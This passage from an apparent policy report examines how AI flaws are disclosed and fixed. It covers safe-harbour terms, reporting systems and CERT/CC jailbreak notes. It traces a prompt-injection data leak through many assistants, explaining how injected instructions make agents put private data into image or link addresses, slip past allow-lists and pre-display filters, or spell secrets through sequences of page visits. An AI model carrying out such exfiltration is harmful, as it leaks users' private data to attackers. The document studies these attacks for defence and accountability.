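The result also depends on whom the researchers tell. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a tool that automatically finds prompt injections against web-browsing agents. The team reported its findings to two agent vendors, neither of which had responded by 16 June 2026. It did not notify OpenAI or Alibaba, because both already studied prompt injection and the team did not consider it a vulnerability that deserved a CVE number. A developer that already knows about prompt injection can still learn from a new working example, though the team's decision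 may be reasonable for a general weakness.

Researchers also decide which outcomes to publish. They have reason to report acknowledgements and CVE numbers, which make a discovery look important, and long lists of refusals, which make the industry look negligent. A prompt, routine repair gives them less to write about. Published tallies may therefore be biased in either direction.

A better record would include every vendor that received a report, whether or not it answered. Researchers would retest each product with the original attack and several variations at set times, such as after one, three and six months. Even then, they would not know whether a vendor changed its product because of the report or had already planned to.

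### Legal protection for researchers

Some flaws never reach a vendor because the finder is afraid to report them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that uncovers flaws, including jailbreaking. A researcher who admitted to such research could lose their account. In the US, a company might also sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

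OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it plagiarised existing images. There is no good estimate of how much research such risks prevent. The evidence on researchers' fears comes mostly from informal discussions among people who had continued their work, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

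The paper proposes that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, which requires them to report flaws promptly, respect other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also agrees not to penalise these researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could review suspensions afterwards.

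Attackers can pose as researchers, as the spies who used Claude did. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, because a company can examine what someone did before deciding whether to sue. The technical promise is riskier because the company may have to let suspicious activity continue. Approving researchers in advance reduces that risk but could exclude capable people without the right connections.

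The paper also argues that a company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved that power at the time. A researcher who embarrasses a company has little protection if the company can later decide that its promise didn't apply.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, although the scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that still no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found some safe harbour in 67% of the policies they studied that mentioned AI, and in 18% of those that did not. But these clauses may cover only conventional security testing.

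The bounty platform HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, waive some of their terms of service and support researchers sued by third parties. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a business whose chatbot runs on another company's model cannot authorise tests of that model.

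HackerOne's announcement named no AI vendor that had adopted the promise. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. Anthropic's own policy supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to coordinate the timing with the company. The US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy did not necessarily cover all AI research.

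### Reporting flaws beyond security

Legal protection does not oblige a vendor to accept a report. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which the vendor states its system's purpose and known limits in advance. The vendor would do this in an extended model card, a public description of the model. Behaviour that contradicts the card would count as a flaw, even if it did not affect security.

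Suppose that a malware detector's card says it misses 10% of malicious files. One missed file is then an expected mistake, but good evidence that it misses 30% would reveal a flaw. The process would work as follows:

1. The finder submits examples of inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The vendor checks the examples and accepts the report, rejects it or asks for more data.
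3. If the vendor rejects it, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the finder.
4. If the report succeeds, the examples become part of a test that runs automatically on later versions of the model.

The last step would help with silent fixes, because the test would show when a flaw disappeared and whether it came back. The panel could also settle disputes over what counts as expected behaviour without the finder having to start a public argument.

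A weakness of the proposal is that vendors write their own cards. In one of the paper's sample statements, the vendor says that its model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. Cattell and colleagues would limit this by automatically including any use that became common, even if the vendor had not planned for it. Vendors might still resist the panel because they would lose the final say over which flaws they recognise.

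In 2025 a larger group proposed a standard form for flaw reports, according to Stanford CRFM. The form would record the affected system, the policy the flaw violates, the steps to reproduce it and, where relevant, how often it occurs. The group also wanted vendors to accept anonymous reports and to pay for safety flaws as well as vulnerabilities. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre, one of the lead authors, complains that people who find a flaw either email the developer and never hear of it again or denounce it on social media. Longpre and colleagues have since built a reporting system, FLARE-AI.

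OpenAI has adopted part of this programme. Its March 2026 bounty pays for some safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as vulnerabilities, including harmful actions by its agents. Piao and colleagues had earlier found that OpenAI sent such reports to an unpaid channel. Google and Anthropic also accepted some reports of this kind by 2025, but the study does not link their policies to these proposals.

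OpenAI's programme still excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risks. The company's own teams decide which reports qualify, and no independent panel hears appeals.

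## What happened to deployed AI systems after flaws were published

A vendor's reply to a report concerns one product, but following a flaw for several years can show whether publication protected other products. The best-documented example is a way of stealing data through web addresses, which became public in April 2023 and was still appearing in new assistants in 2026.

In attacks such as EchoLeak, a prompt injection gets an assistant to write private data into the address of an image, and the browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it requests the image. A link can leak data the same way if the user clicks it or the application fetches a preview of the page.

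### From ChatGPT to Copilot Cowork

Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, describes Roman Samoilenko's early public version of the attack. A website altered the text that visitors copied from it, so that they pasted the attacker's instructions into ChatGPT. A one-pixel image then sent their chat data to the attacker.

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the leak to OpenAI in early April 2023. He also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft blocked such images in May. OpenAI's first fix came in December, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The fix covered only the web version of ChatGPT, and even there some images from unknown sites still loaded.

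Both companies had a private report and could read about the attack in public, so publicity cannot explain why one took about seven months longer than the other. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls that OpenAI had no bug bounty in early 2023 and showed little interest in fixing the problem.

Rehberger later found ways around the December fix and reported them in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes some that still worked in 2025. OpenAI strengthened the protection around August 2025, the month Rehberger published a report on an AI tool every day. The timing is consistent with public pressure having prompted the change, but OpenAI may already have been preparing it.

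The table lists other products that had the leak. Most of the dates are when Willison, who collects such cases on his blog, wrote about them.

| Public report | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Partial fix in December 2023, stronger one around August 2025 |
| 2023 | Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Fixed in May 2023 |
| June 2024 | GitHub Copilot Chat | Blocked images from untrusted sites |
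| August 2024 | Google AI Studio | None recorded at the time |
| August 2024 | Slack AI | Described the behaviour as intended |
| October 2024 | Le Chat (Mistral) | Restricted images |
| December 2024 | Grok (xAI) | Closed the reports as "Informational" |
| December 2024 | Claude's iPhone app (Anthropic) | Fixed |
| May 2025 | GitLab Duo | Limited links and images to trusted sites |
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Fixed before publication |
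| August 2025 | Cursor, connected to the task tracker Jira | Called it a known issue and advised users to connect only trusted data |
| September 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Corrected its list of approved sites and restricted links |
| October 2025 | Comet (Perplexity) and Fellou, two AI browsers | Unclear whether either vendor fixed it |
| November 2025 | Antigravity (Google) | Called an image leak intended, but listed data leaks as a known issue it was working on |
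| January 2026 | Superhuman AI | Fixed |
| May 2026 | Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | No fix announced at publication |

The table leaves out Google's Bard and NotebookLM, Writer.com and Amazon Q, all of which Willison had counted as earlier examples by June 2024.

### Whether later products avoided the leak

The products changed over these three years, even though the leak kept returning. Several early products seem to have loaded any image the model's output linked to. Later ones more often had a list of approved sites, but researchers found gaps in the lists. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form will store data sent to it in a URL. Antigravity's browser could visit a site built to record incoming requests.

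Many vendors had evidently learned that loading images from any site is dangerous, but fewer had realised that one unsafe page on an approved site makes the whole list of approved sites unsafe.

Microsoft fixed the leak in Bing Chat, then had to fix it again in other products. A year after EchoLeak used a Teams address to get past Microsoft's list of approved sites, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This time the approved site was Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address it receives. Copilot also displayed its answer while still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the filter that should have disabled it had run. A comparable problem with filtering text as it appeared in GitLab Duo had become public in May 2025.

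Both parts of SearchLeak had public precedents, one of them in the same product. Microsoft patched SearchLeak as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that works through a user's email, files and messages, shows how a new feature can reopen the leak. Microsoft's documentation said the agent asks permission before sending anything, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it did not ask before sending messages to the user's own account. Those messages could contain outside images, and the agent could obtain download links that work for anyone who has them. A prompt injection made the agent put such links into image addresses in a message to the user. When the user opened the message, the attacker received the links.

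The injection took up five lines of an 81-line instruction file, the kind users download to teach the agent a task. It worked in all five trials. The agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents with Claude Opus 4.7, then the more advanced model on offer, than on the automatic setting.

PromptArmor, a security vendor, treated one leak in Microsoft Copilot Cowork as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug, and published it to warn users. Administrators could block file downloads, but users could then open the affected files only in a browser. PromptArmor reported another leak in the same product privately on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed a fix 56 days later, on 19 August (PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*).

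Link previews are another example. In August 2024 Rehberger warned that chat services such as Slack fetch every link posted in them, so an assistant could leak data without anyone clicking, and pointed out a setting that turns the previews off. PromptArmor later tested AI agents in messaging apps and found that one of them, OpenClaw, was exposed to such leaks by default when used through Telegram.

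### Designs meant to prevent it

Some vendors designed around the leak from the start. When Anthropic released a tool in September 2025 that lets Claude open web pages, it described the risk in the documentation and barred Claude from composing addresses. Claude could open only those that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's messages or in search results. An instruction to add someone's secrets to an address would therefore fail, however persuasive it was.

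OpenAI takes a related approach in ChatGPT, described in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). ChatGPT loads a link if its exact address is in an index of public pages, which a crawler builds without access to any conversation. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites because many respectable sites forward visitors elsewhere, and because a list would trigger frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

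Neither design closes the leak completely, for a reason Rehberger had demonstrated in December 2023. An attacker can set up one ordinary page for each letter and digit and have the assistant visit them in order, spelling out the secret. None of the 36 addresses contains private data, but the sequence does. If the attacker has n such pages, each visit can carry

log₂ n bits

which is about 5 bits for 36 pages and 10 bits for 1,000. With 1,000 pages, each standing for three digits, a six-digit login code would take two visits. Rehberger suggested stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make the trick harder but not impossible.

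In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used the same idea against Claude. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site of nested links and had Claude spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following them. Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally, and it stopped Claude from following such links. By then, the spelling trick had been public for two and a half years as an attack on a rival's product.

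### What the recurrences say about the baseline

Willison's blog has 45 posts about attacks of this general type, and Rehberger speaks of dozens of vulnerabilities like the one he reported in 2023. Neither figure shows how common the leak is, which would require

share of products with the leak = products found with it ÷ products tested

The table doesn't show how common the leak is. Its 17 products would be half of those tested if researchers had tried 34, but only 1% if they had tried 1,700. Nobody has published the total, because a researcher whose attack fails has little to write about. Popular products also attract more testing. A list of failures would leave out Google's Gemini, which does not render outside images, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which gained internet access in June 2025 with the setting off by default.

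The table is therefore weak evidence about the average product. It is better evidence about the security baseline, which depends on the weaker products, because a few failures are enough to show how secure those are. Many of the failures came from Microsoft, Google and Salesforce, which almost certainly had enough staff and money. After three years of publicity, even the largest vendors were still releasing products without a reliable defence against a leak that Microsoft had blocked in Bing Chat in May 2023.

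The comparison is a little unfair to the newer products, because Bing Chat mainly had to stop loading images, while an agent that sends email and opens web pages can contact a server in many more ways. But some of the failures had simpler causes. Rehberger found that OpenAI had not added its own protection to ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. He thinks developers inside a large company may not know that a fix exists, so publishing a flaw does not guarantee that the team building the next product will hear of it.

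Vendors may also feel little urgency. Willison said in December 2025 that there were no headline-grabbing cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm. Rehberger worries that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Criminals may also have easier ways to steal data, in which case vendors that delayed repairs took a smaller risk than researchers thought.

### Attacks on Ray

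Attackers have been much more active against AI software that organisations run on their own servers. Ray, an open-source framework maintained by the company Anyscale, spreads AI work across a group of machines called a cluster. Anyone who can reach Ray's control page over the network can give Ray code to run, and the page originally had no login.

In late 2023 researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, Ray's lack of a login (CVE-2023-48022). Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray is meant to run other people's code, so operators have to isolate their clusters from untrusted machines. Anyscale feared that a login would give users a false sense of security, but promised to add one eventually as an extra layer of defence.

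The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) gives 28 November 2023 as its publication date. The vendor Oligo Security found that an intruder had opened remote access to a Ray cluster on 5 September, 84 days earlier, in the first recorded attack. The CVE entry therefore cannot have alerted the first attackers, but it may have helped later ones, since the first cryptocurrency miner that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, 85 days after publication. By March 2024 Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters, from which attackers stole passwords and computing power.

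Publishing the flaw helped defenders less than it should have. Anyscale disputed the flaw, so the CVE entry was labelled "disputed", and many scanning tools skip entries with that label. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not include the flaw. Security teams that relied on these tools would have received no warning. Oligo benefits from pointing out what scanners miss because it sells a product that monitors software while it runs, but anyone can check the label.

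The publicity around Oligo's report did not end the attacks either. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers, which may have been active since September 2024. It also reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Exposure clearly rose after the flaw became widely known, but the size of the increase is uncertain because some of the servers are decoys set up by researchers, and one of the newer report's charts describes the growth as only tenfold.

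Oligo got the attackers' account on the code-sharing site GitLab removed on 5 November 2025. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, and when they lost their repository there on 17 November, they opened another the same day.

Ray version 2.52.0 added a form of login, which users have to switch on themselves. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* says that Anyscale reconsidered its position only after the first wave of attacks. Anyscale had promised the feature before Oligo's report, though the attacks may have sped up its release. Another security company obtained a separate CVE number for the insecure default of leaving login off, but the CVE programme withdrew it in December 2025, partly because the default did not count as a vulnerability under Ray's own security model (National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025)).

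Attackers have since used at least one other flaw in Ray. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it.

### Attacks on Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI applications. Its makers, unlike Ray's, accepted the flaw and fixed it. CVE-2025-3248 let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. It became public in early April 2025, and CISA had listed it as exploited by 6 May (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*), so the first attack must have come within about a month.

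The fix added a login to the part of Langflow named in the report. Another part, which has to stay open so that the public can use finished applications, also ran code supplied by strangers. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* gives 8 April 2026 as the deadline for federal agencies to fix this second flaw, CVE-2026-33017. The developers had fixed the reported flaw without finding a similar one, much as Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without finding SearchLeak.

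Another flaw, CVE-2025-34291, was publicly reported in December 2025. CISA listed it as exploited in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). The first attack therefore came at most about five months after the report, and it may have come much earlier, because CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack.

Censys (2026), which scans the internet and sells the results, found that the number of Langflow installations reachable from the internet rose by 169% in nine months. It counted 18 CVEs for Langflow between 2024 and 2026, four of them on CISA's list. Across 43 AI tools, the number of exposed addresses rose from about 183,000 in October 2025 to over 294,000.

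These counts may include fully patched installations, so they don't show how many systems are vulnerable. But with 2.69 times as many Langflow installations online, the number of vulnerable ones falls only if the vulnerable share drops by more than 63%. Even if publication persuaded most existing users to patch, attackers could still have more targets than before because of the many new users.

### Whether models have become harder to attack

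The evidence on models is more encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Vendors guard biology more heavily than most subjects, so the improvement elsewhere is probably smaller.

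Vendors publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test in which a single attempt succeeded just under 5% of the time, ten attempts about a third of the time and a hundred attempts 63% of the time. An attacker who can retry freely would therefore succeed more often than not. Competing models did worse. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

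The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the success of prompt injections depends on the setting. In a coding test, they never worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked about 18% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was about 79% without the safeguards and 57% with them.

These rates cover only the attacks a vendor chose, and a skilled person targeting one product can succeed much more often. PromptArmor's five successes out of five included Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than either of those. In August 2026, Rehberger reported an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5, that worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the automatic safety check blocked the agent's command.

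Resistance to jailbreaks has probably improved, at least for the best-guarded subjects, and resistance to prompt injection has improved in some settings. It is very hard to say how much of this is due to publication, because vendors also test their own models before release and receive attacks privately from bounty hunters, contest organisers and government testers. They have added separate filters around the model, which can lower the success rate of attacks even if the model is no more resistant. More capable models may also be better at recognising attacks, although Copilot Cowork's results with Opus 4.7 show that greater capability can make a successful attack more harmful.

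The tests also change. A vendor that switches to harder attacks will report a higher attack success rate, even though its model may be safer. If the vendor instead keeps the same attacks and trains the model against them, the reported rate will fall, but the model may not be any safer.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by keeping two sets of equally effective attacks, publishing one and keeping the other secret from everyone, including the vendors. They would then try both on later models:

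effect of publication = fall in success of published attacks − fall in success of secret attacks

Better models and filters should weaken both the published and the secret attacks, so the difference between the two sets would come mainly from vendors and others having read the published one. The comparison would still miss the effect of any general lessons that vendors learned from the published attacks if those lessons also helped block the secret ones. Researchers would also have to match the two sets carefully, since the public jailbreaks that Unit 42 tested had not all become less effective to the same degree.

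## Flaws that affect several vendors, and the bodies set up to share them

Microsoft's 2023 fix for the image leak in Bing Chat did not protect other companies' assistants, and the leak kept coming back. One remedy is to tell every affected vendor at the same time. Coordinators have done this with a few AI flaws, and since 2025 companies and governments have set up or proposed several channels to do so routinely.

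### Two jailbreaks on eight services

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on several chatbots with almost identical wording. One, which its finder called Inception, affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. The other affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks minor on their own, but thought their wide reach raised the risk of someone using them to produce phishing emails or malware.

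CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025. It had told the vendors privately beforehand, though not all at the same time.

| Vendor | Date of CERT/CC's notice | Days before publication | Statement in the vendor's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Google | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
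| OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April 2025 | 17 | None |

X had about a third as much time as the first five vendors. The note gives no reason for the delay. CERT/CC may have learned late that Grok was affected or struggled to find the right contact. Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is among the affected services, so readers can't tell whether anyone warned the company.

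DeepSeek replied that the report described a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural weakness. It also thought the internal details its model seemed to reveal were hallucinations. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception but also names it among the services on which Inception worked. CERT/CC and DeepSeek seem to have disagreed more about what counts as a vulnerability than about what the chatbot did.

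CERT/CC also wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The vendor entries do not support this, since only DeepSeek's contains a statement, and it mentions no specific change. A company choosing between Claude and Gemini that spring could not learn from the note whether either had been fixed.

### Time Bandit

A vendor entry with no statement is poor evidence that the vendor ignored a report. CERT/CC's earlier note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), covers a jailbreak called Time Bandit. CERT/CC told OpenAI about it on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later, on 30 January. OpenAI's entry again has no statement, but the main text quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and reports that the company had mitigated the flaw. Some of the six vendors with no statement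 in the April note may have answered CERT/CC by another route.

When a note covers only one vendor, readers know who made the repair. CERT/CC had also reproduced Time Bandit several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the offending prompt, said that the prompt broke the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. Any vendor that screens prompts could use this detail to check whether its own filter stops the model from answering. The April note has no comparable detail about any of the eight services.

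The CERT/CC note on Time Bandit mentions no tests on chatbots other than ChatGPT, so the jailbreak may have worked on others too. Dave Kuszmar, who reported it, also reported Inception. CERT/CC wrote to OpenAI about Inception five weeks after publishing the Time Bandit note. This fits the complaint that blocking one successful prompt only leads researchers to the next.

### Coding tools and connectors

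Flaws that let an attacker run code have a clearer public record than jailbreaks. Most of the flaws found in the 2025 IDEsaster investigation of AI coding tools received CVE numbers, but CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks lists none. Scanning software can match a CVE number to the products a company has installed, so users of the coding tools were more likely to get an automatic warning than users of the chatbots.

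Giving each flaw its own number can also make a common cause harder to notice. The maker of an untested coding assistant may see two dozen flaws in other companies' products and conclude that they are irrelevant to its own. CERT/CC avoided this problem by covering all the chatbots in one note and calling the jailbreaks systemic in the title.

When a flaw affects a connector between a model and a tool, the framework's maker and the model's developer may each leave the repair to the other. A coordinator can bring the two companies together, but it cannot make either of them fix the flaw.

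### How far one case can be trusted

Inception shows that a single jailbreak can work on most of the leading chatbots, and that a coordinator can reach at least seven of their makers within about five weeks. It does not show how common such flaws are, because CERT/CC would have had no reason to write a note about several vendors if the jailbreak had affected only one. Measured rates of transfer between models are a better guide to how common they are.

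The case also leaves open whether CERT/CC's notices caused the repairs. A vendor could have noticed the jailbreak in its own traffic, or released a new model that happened to resist it. To find out more, researchers would have had to test all eight services on the day of the first notice, just before publication and again some weeks later. They could then have calculated

repair rate = services that resist the jailbreak and its variants at the later test ÷ services on which it worked at the start

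Inception affected eight vendors, but nobody has published how many of them repaired it. A high share of repairs before publication would count in favour of private notices. If most repairs came afterwards, publicity would deserve more of the credit, although routine updates would account for some repairs in both periods.

### What FLARE-AI's designers found

Seven vendors learned of Inception because its finder reported it to a coordinator. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers have never heard of CERT/CC, one such coordinator, while designing FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting AI flaws. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, those of coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases of AI incidents.

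The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms often left out information that recipients needed. AI vendors wanted to know the version of the model and whether the finder had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Recipients also considered it critical to know whether the finder had already published the flaw, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

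The comparison found little evidence that AI vendors share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues suspect that competition discourages sharing. However, a comparison of forms and policies would miss most private sharing, and some vendors say they share flaws privately.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Nine of the experts worked for AI companies, all of them well-known firms such as Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere. The design may therefore suit vendors with a security team better than start-ups that receive reports through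 a shared inbox.

### How FLARE-AI routes a report

A single report is supposed to reach many recipients as follows:

1. The finder answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it on purpose. The answers determine which later questions appear. FLARE-AI sends anyone reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities instead, because even holding the evidence can be illegal.
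2. The finder names the affected systems and describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough report can fill up to 30.
3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients, including the vendors of the named systems, coordinators and incident databases.
4. The finder chooses the recipients and sends the report, or downloads it and sends it by hand.
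5. The recipients assess it. CERT/CC receives its copy through VINCE, its platform for coordinating disclosure. Its experts can then alert other vendors, publish a note or issue a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

The suggested recipients depend on which systems the finder names, and a finder who has tried an attack only on ChatGPT will probably name only ChatGPT. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, says finders generally don't check whether other vendors share a weakness. CERT/CC could check when it reviews the report. FLARE-AI makes that review easier to request, but CERT/CC staff still have to find time to do it.

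*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, at its release on 1 July 2026, as a demonstration that could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it listed the recipients and produced a file for the finder to send. This is still useful, since filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

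Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues leave this to future research. Even if every report were delivered perfectly, vendors would not have to accept them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Some AI vendors already share information about flaws with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the members' March 2025 agreement to exchange information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to manipulate a model or gain access to it, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

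The Forum had already tried this informally, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. Those flaws came from Anthropic's own research and were already public or about to be. A vendor may be less free to share an outsider's confidential report, because the finder may expect the vendor to keep it secret.

The agreement also limits how members may use the information. For example, they can use it to test their own systems, improve their detection of attacks or create training data that closes a known safety gap. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. These rules should make it less risky to tell a competitor about a weakness, if members trust each other to follow them.

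Few results are public. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not published the number of flaws shared, an example of a repair or the time repairs took.

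The claimed improvements are plausible, because even one working jailbreak can help a vendor train a filter against similar attacks. But it is hard to tell from the public evidence whether members exchange ten jailbreaks a year or a thousand. For each quarter, the Forum could publish the number of flaws shared, how many members found that their own products were affected, and how many of those products resisted a new test three months later. These totals would not reveal any attacks.

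The Forum's membership is a more serious limit. Five of the eight services that Inception affected belong to Forum members, so a warning sent only through the Forum would have missed the other three, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral. Attacks that work on the most robust models tend to work on weaker ones too, so some of the companies outside the Forum probably need its warnings more than the members do.

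Members also use the Forum to protect their own commercial interests. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes how the three companies exchange information to detect covert distillation by Chinese competitors. This shows that rivals will cooperate against a shared outside threat, but it is weaker evidence of whether a company will volunteer a flaw that might embarrass it.

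### Gold Eagle

The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, mainly handles vulnerabilities that AI systems find in software, whether or not the software involves AI. A flaw in an AI tool such as Langflow could qualify, but a jailbreak like Inception is outside its purpose.

President Trump ordered the creation of the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it together. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, can take part voluntarily. Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials declined to name the participating companies.

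Gold Eagle is meant to stop companies from duplicating each other's scans for vulnerabilities. A White House official also promised that engineers from government and industry would decide which flaws were most urgent and help to fix them. CISA later described a more modest role, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, in which Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then become cases in VINCE, the platform that also receives FLARE-AI's reports. A large increase in software vulnerability reports could therefore leave the people handling VINCE cases less time for flaws in AI systems.

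Several critics doubt that collecting reports would solve much. In TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, Tyler Fordham of the security services company Dark Wolf warns that raw, automated alerts would exhaust the teams that install patches. Joshua Copeland, cybersecurity director at the software company Crescendo, wants each report independently checked and ranked partly by whether attackers are already using the flaw. Luta Security says a clearinghouse without the internal capacity to process reports is like "an organism without a digestive system".

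CISA's description answers part of this criticism, since Gold Eagle does check reports and remove duplicates. The shortage of people to make repairs is harder to solve. Better sorting would save software maintainers some time, but someone still has to write, test and release a patch for each valid report. If the promised engineers do a substantial share of that work, they may be the most useful part of the scheme. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports similarly mixed views among experts, who thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to patch first.

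K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) quotes the White House as saying at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. As of early December 2026, there were no public figures on how many reports it had received or how many flaws its participants had fixed. Repair times would be worth publishing, but short ones would not by themselves show that Gold Eagle had sped up repairs, because it gives priority to urgent flaws, which vendors would probably have fixed faster than average without it.

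### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

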